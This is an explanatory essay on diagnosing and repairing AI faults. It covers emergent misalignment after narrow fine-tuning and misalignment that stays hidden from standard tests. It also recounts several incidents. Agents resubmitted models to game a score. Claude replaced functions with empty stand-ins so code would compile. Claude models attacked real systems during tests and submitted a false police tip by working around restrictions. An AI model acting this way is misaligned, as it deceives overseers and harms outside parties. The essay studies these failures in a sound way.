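Developers usually correct a broader pattern of behavior with further training, called fine-tuning. Nobody chooses which weights change or what else the changes affect, and the side effects can be strange.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment on it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also produced claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice for people who had only said they were bored. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful aims or values its makers did not intend. The original model gave no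 misaligned answers. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate rose to about 50%.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They tested several simpler explanations. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, so training on code was not enough by itself. A model trained to accept harmful requests had a different fault. It complied with bad requests but volunteered bad advice less widely. The broad effect seemed to disappear when users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

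The effect also occurs after training on data other than code. Other researchers produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. Betley and colleagues found it after training on number sequences that often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

These rates depend heavily on the questions and on who marks the answers, so the 20% figure does not mean that one in five answers would be harmful in ordinary use. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored by different judges or against different thresholds. The paper also notes that a single rate hides differences between faults. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommended harmful things directly.

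Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread. One explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Strengthening one feature also strengthens others that share its neurons, much as raising w₁ disturbed fact B. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) attributes this explanation to Minegishi and co-workers.

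Another explanation is that the model has already learned something like a set of characters from human writing, and that fine-tuning moves it towards a malicious one. This may be an easier way to fit the examples than learning to be careless only about code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research that found that different kinds of bad training lead to a shared internal direction (a pattern of activity across many neurons) for general misalignment, and that this general solution is more stable than a narrow one.

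The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter this internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data involved the same small set of internal directions, which existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during training prevented the broad misalignment, and adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced it. Editing the weights after training did not remove it. Developers may therefore have a better remedy if they know about the danger before training.

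### Repairs that hide the fault

Steering works on the same internal activity, but while the model is running. The developer finds a direction associated with a quality such as honesty and adds it at some layer whenever the model writes:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

Activation steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, and setting its strength to zero removes the correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested it on Llama-3.3-70B after training on risky financial advice had raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Two versions of steering towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. On a separate honesty test, the steered model did better than the original had before the bad training, so steering corrected the quality it targeted but left about half of the wider problem.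 A maintainer can delete a steering direction as easily as a written rule, but cannot tell from inspecting it which other answers it will affect.

The obvious remedy is to train the model again on good examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) further trained a GPT-4o model, previously trained on insecure code, on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Its rate of misaligned answers to the usual questions fell to 0.1%. The rate was 0.41% when the researchers asked it to format its answers as a Python program, which resembled the bad training data. An ordinary GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format. The retraining greatly reduced the misalignment, but the usual test missed much of what remained.

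More alarmingly, when the bad data was diluted to 20% insecure code, a GPT-4o model trained on the mixture gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned in the programming format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes that contained poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

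Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the insecure code written for a security class, which had seemed harmless in the earlier work. GPT-4.1 models trained on it did well on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing class materials. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

Some developers use a related precaution called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that would explain the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", so that the model has less reason to become malicious in general. They remove the instruction when people use the model. This reduced the fault on the usual questions, but other instructions brought it back, including one that told the model to be direct and honest. Training the model on its own answers, or including written reasoning in the examples, reduced the fault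 further but did not eliminate it.

Retraining on cleaner data would avoid some of these problems, but the data are hard to clean. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, then removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, even though a person reading them would have found nothing wrong. In a rule-based program, a maintainer who deletes a bad rule knows it is gone, though other rules may still reach the same bad conclusion.

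### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a developer repairs a model, tests it 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of getting such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably possible is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

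When a network passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out a rate that high. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had asked one question a week, that rate would have meant half a million failures every week. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

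The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of eight questions. If these 800 answers had come from a random sample of what users ask, finding no failures would have put the failure rate below about 0.4%. But answers to eight questions are weak evidence about how a model will answer other questions. The model trained on fish recipes failed in the kind of conversation that the eight questions did not cover, so collecting more answers to them would not have revealed the problem.

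Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

A developer who knows what caused a fault can go beyond standard tests and check the conditions where the fault may have survived. Pomerleau knew that his network had relied on grass, so he could test it on roads with guardrails. Someone who knows that a model learned from insecure code can test it with questions formatted like a program. OpenAI responded to its own failure by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to expert testers' impressions, and planning trials with volunteers before some releases. All of these measures widen the range of conditions in which a fault could appear before most users encounter it.

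### AI agents that search for repairs

Much repair work is trial and error, and by 2026 AI agents could do some of it well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, invented claims and leaks of private information. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to two days. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour, and post the score for the others to see.

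Chen and colleagues designed the score to discourage narrow fixes. For each of several tests of a fault, they measured how much of the distance to a perfect result a method had covered:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They multiplied these fractions and took a root, the geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would get zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

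The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues found that repairs optimised for only one test did not carry over to others, which fits the history of knowledge editing.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison mainly shows how useful quick, inexpensive experiments are.

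A monitor detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from these attempts.

In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using behavioural audits covering all ten faults together. Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

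These substantial results make it much easier to look for a repair, but the checks for regressions were less thorough. A method failed only if one of three general abilities dropped by more than noise could explain, so the tests could miss smaller losses and damage to anything they did not measure. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive later training on other tasks.

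The agents also need a score to measure whether they have improved the model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much safety research has no such score, and that agents may produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Sycophancy was one of the ten faults the agents reduced, using tests people had already built. In April 2025 OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so agents optimising its existing scores would have had no reason to reject the update.

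## Programs written by evolutionary search or by AI

Nobody can read a trained network's weights as statements, so anyone who repairs one has to rely on tests. Evolutionary search can instead produce a program in ordinary symbols that no person wrote. Matthias nevertheless ranked such programs as more obscure than neural networks, because the programmer does not know the machine-written code and cannot check it for errors.

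### Branches that do nothing

In Matthias's maze, each string of turns is a genome, and each turn is a gene with two possible values, left or right. A string's fitness is a score for how far it gets. The score has to reward partial success, because there are 2²⁰ possible strings of twenty turns, about a million, and if only the complete route scored anything, the computer would be guessing. When the score rises with each correct turn, selection can keep a string that is half right and breed from it.

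In genetic programming, researchers often represent the programs as trees. Suppose the goal is a program that doubles a number x, and the search produces this:

(x + x) + (x − x) × (x + 7)

```
+
├── +
│   ├── x
│   └── x
└── ×
    ├── −
    │   ├── x
    │   └── x
    └── +
        ├── x
        └── 7
```

The program is correct, but x − x is always 0, so the lower branch evaluates to 0. Only three of the eleven points in the tree are needed.

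Selection on the score alone does not remove this useless code, and breeding can favour it. Crossover picks a point in the tree and replaces the branch that starts there with a branch from another program. If it picks one of the eleven points at random, it has a 3 in 11 chance (27%) of landing in x + 7, where a replacement makes no difference to the answer. In the plain program x + x, almost any replacement would spoil the answer. The longer program is therefore more likely to have offspring that work, although its own score is no better. The replacement may also be larger than the branch it replaces. If x + 7 grew to thirty points, a replacement at 30 of the program's 38 points (79%) would be harmless. Researchers call this growth bloat.

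Algebra can simplify the example. A simplifying program replaces x − x with 0, then 0 × (x + 7) with 0, leaving x + x. But the expression (x − x) × (1 ÷ (x − 3)) equals 0 for every number except 3, where the division fails, so deleting it changes what happens at 3. Testing can also mislead, because a branch that runs only when x exceeds 1,000 appears to do nothing in tests that use only numbers up to 1,000. No procedure can decide for every possible program whether a given branch affects the output, though simplification tools can do so in many everyday cases.

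### The circuit with disconnected parts

The best-known evolved design that proved hard to explain is an electronic circuit. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes how he evolved it on a 100-cell corner of a physical chip whose cells a computer could rewire. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

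The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson did not provide a clock, which would have made the task easy. Many people thought the task was impossible without one, because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds and the tones' cycles last around 100,000 times longer.

He started with fifty random strings, loaded each onto the chip, played it ten short bursts of sound, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier attempts had failed because the score depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements didn't raise it. No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By generation 220 the best circuit was roughly copying its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared.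 The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

To find out which parts mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring and discarded everything with no path to the output, which removed about half the cells and wires. He then ran a program that fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of these had no path to the output. Fixing one such cell severely damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

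Selection may explain the large number of useless cells. Thompson notes that evolved circuits tend, under common conditions, to become less sensitive to mutations, and a mutation is less likely to damage a circuit that depends on fewer cells. Bloat in programs protects working code in a similar way.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same 1,800 bits into another part of the chip, the score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

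Later analysis explained much of this, but not how the circuit measured the length of an input pulse while apparently inactive. The circuit came to rest within 20 nanoseconds of the start of each pulse and stayed inactive until the pulse ended. Within another 200 nanoseconds, it gave the right answer for the pulse's length. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could reproduce this. The investigators guessed that some unintended capacitance in the chip was slowly charging or discharging, but they could not confirm it.

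They did work out how the rest of the circuit turned this tiny effect into a steady output. The disconnected cells all lay on or beside paths where small delays were critical, which explained their influence. They also showed that every pulse reset the circuit to the same state, so it was unlikely to start behaving erratically after months of use. An engineer could use that finding to decide whether to rely on the circuit, even though the timing mechanism was still unexplained.

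Matthias's description of obscurity fits this circuit well, even though Thompson had all 1,800 bits of the code and could read them. The missing explanation lay in the physical properties of the silicon, which are part of what Creel calls the level of the particular run. Engineers normally avoid such problems by imposing a clock and keeping the parts of a design separate, but Thompson deliberately left out both restrictions. An evolved program that runs on an ordinary computer benefits from the restrictions that the computer's designers imposed.

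### Evolved programs that people can read

The designer of an evolved program also keeps more control than Matthias acknowledged. The designer still chooses the operations and inputs that programs are built from, such as +, × and x in the doubling example, and writes the fitness test. The resulting program is a list of symbols that an investigator can edit and run one step at a time.

Newer systems produce code that is easier to follow because language models propose the variations. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, people write the outline of a program and leave one function for the system to improve. A language model receives some of the best versions so far and writes a new one. The system runs it, scores it and stores it if it works. Selection also favours shorter programs, which counteracts bloat.

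FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid three points wide in every direction, chosen so that no three lie on a line, where lines may wrap round the grid's edges. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. FunSearch wrote a short program that built one of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Researchers also read a program it had written for a closely related problem and noticed that the program treated certain groups of coordinates in the same way, a symmetry they had not known about. When they restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, they got better results than FunSearch had found without the restriction.

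AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, can change much larger pieces of code. It produced a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Google chose the rule over a neural network trained with deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers could more easily read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

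This is strong evidence against Matthias's ranking, although both examples are short programs that their makers had reason to publicise. A long evolved program full of inert branches may be very hard to explain, and it has no author to ask about its purpose. An investigator can still find the lines that use a given value and change one without altering the rest, which is not possible with a network's shared weights. Evolution can also produce neural networks, as Matthias mentions, and those are as hard to read as any others. A system's transparency therefore depends much more on its form than on whether evolution produced it.

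### Readable code that fewer people read

The mathematicians learned from FunSearch's program because they took the time to study it. Language models now write code much faster than people can study it, so a readable program may still contain large parts that nobody has read.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and found that output per developer had doubled after ten months. By then the company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI.

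Reviewing changed even more than writing:

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes made in the earlier period, 11 had no human review. A later period of the same length would have 310 changes, about 99 of them without human review, which is nine times as many.

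The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, breakdowns and code that has become harder to maintain. Someone has to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change before reversing that change, and fewer people were now looking. The study also covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

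*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider survey of code from 224 organisations that work on AI, found that people are reading less closely elsewhere too. Reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the others. The 46% figure may include AI-written code that left no trace, so the survey cannot show how much attention people still give to code written by hand.

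Unread code is opaque to an investigator only in practice. Matthias's coder could explain every statement because the coder had written it. The person responsible for an AI-written change may have to read it for the first time when something goes wrong, but can do so if there is time.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is a good test of how far other checks can replace reading the code. Its creator had written it in the language Zig and was tired of bugs in which the program used memory after releasing it or never released it. Rust prevents many of these bugs because its compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that breaks the ownership rules.

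*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun, so he has an interest in the project's success, but he describes its failures in unusual detail. Up to 64 copies worked at once. For each piece of code, two other copies acted as reviewers. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

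The compiler at first reported about 16,000 errors. When told to get the code to compile, Claude began replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did none of the original functions' work. Sumner had to change the instructions to stop this. Rust code that compiled could still mishandle memory where it interacted with older libraries written in C. In one case, the new code would have released memory that one of these libraries was still using, but one of the reviewing copies caught the error before the code was added.

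Most of the confidence came from Bun's existing tests, which could run on both versions because they were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. On one Linux system, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version after it had passed every test on every type of computer that Bun supports and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He had read a lot of the code alongside the original, but more than a million lines had been added, so he relied mainly on checking that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies.

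The rewrite fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known regressions. One regression came from a line that added a file to a list and checked the result. The line looked almost identical in the two languages, but Rust removes that type of check from the version it prepares for users, and the instruction to add the file was removed too. The developers' debugging version worked correctly because it kept the whole line.

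Another regression was visible in the code. Claude had set a storage limit to 64, where the original used 2,048, and left a comment calling the number a temporary stand-in, so anyone who read the comment could have asked whether the number had been replaced. The lower limit allowed only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded it.

Bun's developers fixed all 19 regressions. Once they had found the cause of one, the repair could be as small as changing a number or replacing a function, and they could see exactly what they had changed, which is not possible when repairing a trained network. Other regressions may remain in behaviour that the tests do not cover.

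### Proofs that a computer checks

Tests cover only selected cases, but a proof can cover every possible case. A programmer who tests addition on a million pairs of numbers may still miss an error in the next pair, whereas a proof that a + b = b + a applies to every pair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof assistant such as Lean needs every step, including the obvious ones that mathematicians normally leave out. Lean's kernel, its core checking program, then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

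In October 2026 the classification of finite simple groups became one of the largest proofs to pass such a check. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

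Reading the Lean proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about four years. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. The work also exposed errors in the published papers. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. One was a flaw in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton and colleagues proved by a different route. Expert readers had not removed these errors from the published record, so in this case the computer's check was stricter than reading.

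A reader can therefore skip the 43.1 million lines, but still has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows why with two lines of code. The first makes a plus sign between whole numbers mean multiplication. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean correctly accepts the proof, since 1 × 0 is 0, but the statement no longer means what a reader would assume. Similarly, if the classification used a faulty definition of a simple group, the kernel would confirm a theorem about something else.

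The guarantee also depends on the kernel's own code. A release note from Lean (2026) describes a bug, fixed on 28 July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement, including a false one. Running a second, independently written checker gives some protection, because it is unlikely to have the same bug. But one false proof passed both the kernel and a week-old version of another checker, nanoda, by exploiting unrelated bugs in the two. These were deliberate attacks, and a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a combination of bugs.

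Programmers can use the same tools to prove that software meets its specification, but the specification has to be complete. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, much as Claude's empty functions satisfied the compiler. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. A proof that the program meets both conditions rules out every wrong answer, though it does not guarantee that the program will finish quickly.

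The proof also doesn't cover the software the program relies on. In 2026 an automated testing tool found that a malformed 156-byte ZIP file could make a program written in Lean write past the end of its memory. The fault was in Lean's supporting code, which every Lean program uses.

Mathematics is the most favourable case because the statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof. Nobody has written down everything that Bun should do, so its tests serve as a partial specification, and they did not catch the 19 regressions. Nobody could write a full specification for a network that recognises wolves, because it would have to define what a wolf looks like in terms of pixels.

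## Systems that learn or act out of their makers' sight

A test or proof applies to a program as it was when somebody checked it. Matthias argued that such checks help little with the machines at the end of his progression, because some keep changing after release and some act where nobody is watching.

He treats these two difficulties as one, and his Mars vehicle has both, since it gathers its own records on another planet. But they can occur separately. A learning machine may behave differently tomorrow even if its maker watches it constantly, and a web crawler may run the same code for years and do damage on a site its maker never looks at. To explain their mistakes, an investigator needs to know what state the learning machine was in at the time, and needs a record of what the crawler did and encountered.

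### A lift that changes while people use it

Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The maker says nobody could have predicted the wait because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

Explaining the wait afterwards is a different task from predicting it, and a much simplified lift shows what it takes. Suppose the controller stores a single number, its estimate of the chance that the next call will come from floor 34, and sends idle lifts there whenever the number is above 0.5. After each call it makes a small correction:

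new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the call came from floor 34 and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary week the estimate is about 0.02. Then a conference opens on floor 34 and every call comes from there. The estimate rises to 0.118 after one call and 0.531 after seven, when idle lifts begin to wait on that floor. By the end of the week it might be 0.95. Seven calls from other floors then bring it down to 0.454, and the idle lifts leave, so anyone still on floor 34 may have a long wait.

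An engineer who opens the controller the next morning finds a normal-looking estimate close to 0.02, because the number that caused the wait is gone. But if the engineer has a copy of the estimate from the start of the week and a list of every call in order, they can repeat the arithmetic to recover the exact value when the executive pressed the button. The same method works for a real controller of this type, though it takes more computation because the controller adjusts many weights. A real controller also sometimes tries an action at random, so the log has to include those random choices.

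Matthias is therefore right that testing before installation could not have covered a conference nobody had planned yet. But it may still be possible to explain the lift's past behaviour, at least as far as recovering the state that produced it.

Repairing the fault is harder. Restoring last week's copy removes the fault but also erases everything useful the lift has learned since, and the same pattern of calls would bring the fault back. A lasting repair has to change how the lift learns or limit what it may do, for instance with a written rule that some lift must answer any call that has waited five minutes. That rule would be as easy to read as one of MYCIN's, and it would still apply however the weights changed.

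### Fixed weights and changing notes

Most language-model agents do not learn the way the lift does. Developers usually fix the weights before release and do not change them until the next version. What happens during use does not alter the network, so test results for the model stay valid until then.

The agent built around the model can still change a lot, because its behaviour depends on everything it reads. A setting, a bug and one extra instruction caused Claude Code's decline in the spring of 2026, with no fault in the weights. An agent's tools can also change, so one that could only read a calendar last month may be able to send invitations this month.

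Memory comes closest to what Matthias had in mind. Many agents save notes and reread them in later sessions. Suppose a travel-booking agent writes "this user always wants the cheapest fare" after one booking, and a month later books a flight with an eleven-hour stop. Its weights haven't changed, but without the note it would have chosen a different flight. The Mars vehicle drove into a hole because of similar records, which it had gathered after launch.

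The AI travel agent is newer than the lift but easier to investigate, because it stores its experience as a written sentence rather than as weights. Anyone can open, understand and delete this note, and an investigator can rerun the booking without it to see whether the choice changes. But the note does not show its source. The user may have said it, or the agent may have inferred it from a single purchase or copied it from a web page, and each case needs a different correction.

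### What it takes to reconstruct a run

During an agent's run, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a search or a command. The tool returns a result, the software adds it to the text, and the model reads the whole text again before its next step. Reconstructing the run requires several records, and they don't all allow the same kind of replay.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Whether it permits a replay |
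|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which weights produced the text | Yes, if the developer has kept them and allows access |
| Instructions and memory | What the agent had read before it acted | Yes, if someone saved them as they stood at the time |
| Random choices | Whether the mistake was typical or a rare accident | Only with the original random numbers and identical arithmetic |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did and what came back | Saved results work until the agent makes a different call |
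| Stated reasoning | What the agent was apparently trying to do | Readable at any time, but a new run may produce other reasoning |
| State of the environment | What was true outside the text | Only in a closed system that someone copied, not on a live website |

Even with the right weights and the right text, the model may not write the same words twice. It picks its words partly at random, so the investigator also needs the random numbers to reproduce them. The arithmetic can also differ slightly between runs. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In a common number format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Servers that handle many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The differences are tiny, but when two words are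 almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

An exact replay is therefore realistic only in a closed environment whose owner has saved everything. For most purposes, an investigator doesn't need one. The investigator can start from the text saved just before the mistake and run the model 100 times with nothing changed, then 100 times with one suspected cause removed. If the mistake occurs in 40 of the unchanged runs and 2 of the altered ones, the suspected cause mattered, even if no run matched the original word for word.

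In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems. The tests told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a real connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) considers whether the model attacked because it thought nothing was real. Investigators edited a saved transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then ran Claude Mythos 5 from that point. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Only the altered run showed that the simulation was not a full explanation, since a reader of the original transcript might reasonably have thought it was.

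### The first mistake in two hundred steps

Long runs are hard to get right, for a simple arithmetical reason. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is

0.99ⁿ

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it has about a 90% chance of finishing 10 steps without a mistake, 37% for 100 steps, and 13% for 200. To finish 200 steps without a mistake nine times out of ten, it would need to succeed at each one about 99.95% of the time.

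In practice, agents do better than this when they notice and correct their mistakes. At one mistake per hundred steps, an agent that corrects none has a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps. Correcting half of them raises the chance to 37%, and correcting nine in ten raises it to 82%. This helps the user but makes failures harder to investigate. An average run of 200 steps contains two mistakes, and many do no lasting harm, so a mistake found in the log may not have caused the failure.

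A failure may also appear long after the mistake that caused it. Suppose an agent is preparing a company's accounts, and at step 12 it reads a column of euros as dollars. It adds, sorts and summarises the figures correctly for the next 180 steps. At step 195 it compares the total with a bank statement and finds that they don't match, which is the first useful evidence of the mistake. An investigator working back from there has to check each earlier result against the one it came from, much as TEIRESIAS worked back from a wrong diagnosis. TEIRESIAS could use MYCIN's history tree, which showed which conclusion depended on which rule. An agent's log records only the order of events, and because the model had all the preceding text in front of it at every step, any of that text could have influenced what it did.

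In a system of several language-model agents, the investigator also has to decide which agent failed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 such systems. Their dataset, Who&When, labels each failure with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. They then tried three ways of getting a language model to identify the agent and the step from the log.

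| What the method had to identify | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The responsible agent | 53.5% |
| The decisive step | 14.2% |

Some methods did worse than random guessing, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, two of the strongest reasoning models of the time, were not good enough to be useful. In a hundred failed runs, the best method would have identified the step that caused the failure in about fourteen. Finding the responsible agent is easier, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. Blaming a single agent can also be artificial. If one agent misreads the currency and another approves the figures without checking, correcting either mistake would prevent the failure.

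These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their successors can follow much longer texts, so an investigator could probably get higher accuracy from a current model. The results still show that an investigator who has a complete log must also work out what went wrong.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On one of the pages, the Philadelphia police asked the public for information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in and submitted the page's form, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders listed.

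The police found out when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News's report on the "false homicide tip" (2026). By then 81 days had passed. Officers searched the website's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. A spam filter, rather than Anthropic's checks or anyone in Philadelphia, had kept the harm small.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among four kinds of unwanted action. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and exceeded the limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local governments. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

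Anthropic attributes most of these cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This describes a pattern in the transcripts and shows what to look for, but it does not explain how training produced the pattern. It also seems to fit the false tip less well than the other cases, because somebody had set up an agent to think of tasks for random pages and perform them, and filling in a form is an obvious task for a page that contains one.

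Anthropic says the instructions were part of the cause. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic added that people give agents vague tasks every day, so better wording in its tests would not be enough. It is changing Claude's training, and it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could check their security and monitoring. Turning off access works whatever the cause, as did OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

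Matthias describes an agent that acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", like a spacecraft beyond the reach of a telescope. In the Philadelphia case, by contrast, a record existed but nobody had looked at it in time. Anthropic could say later which model had acted, on what date, and with what task.

The volume of these records helps explain the delay. When Anthropic first searched for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, it used AI agents to go through about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from test runs that were later found to have had internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while collecting material for outside investigators, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which would take a person around 900 years to read at one a minute,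 nonstop. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The new search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the four known cases again is a sensible check on the search, but four cases are too few to show that it would catch every kind of incident.

### Twelve hundred agents

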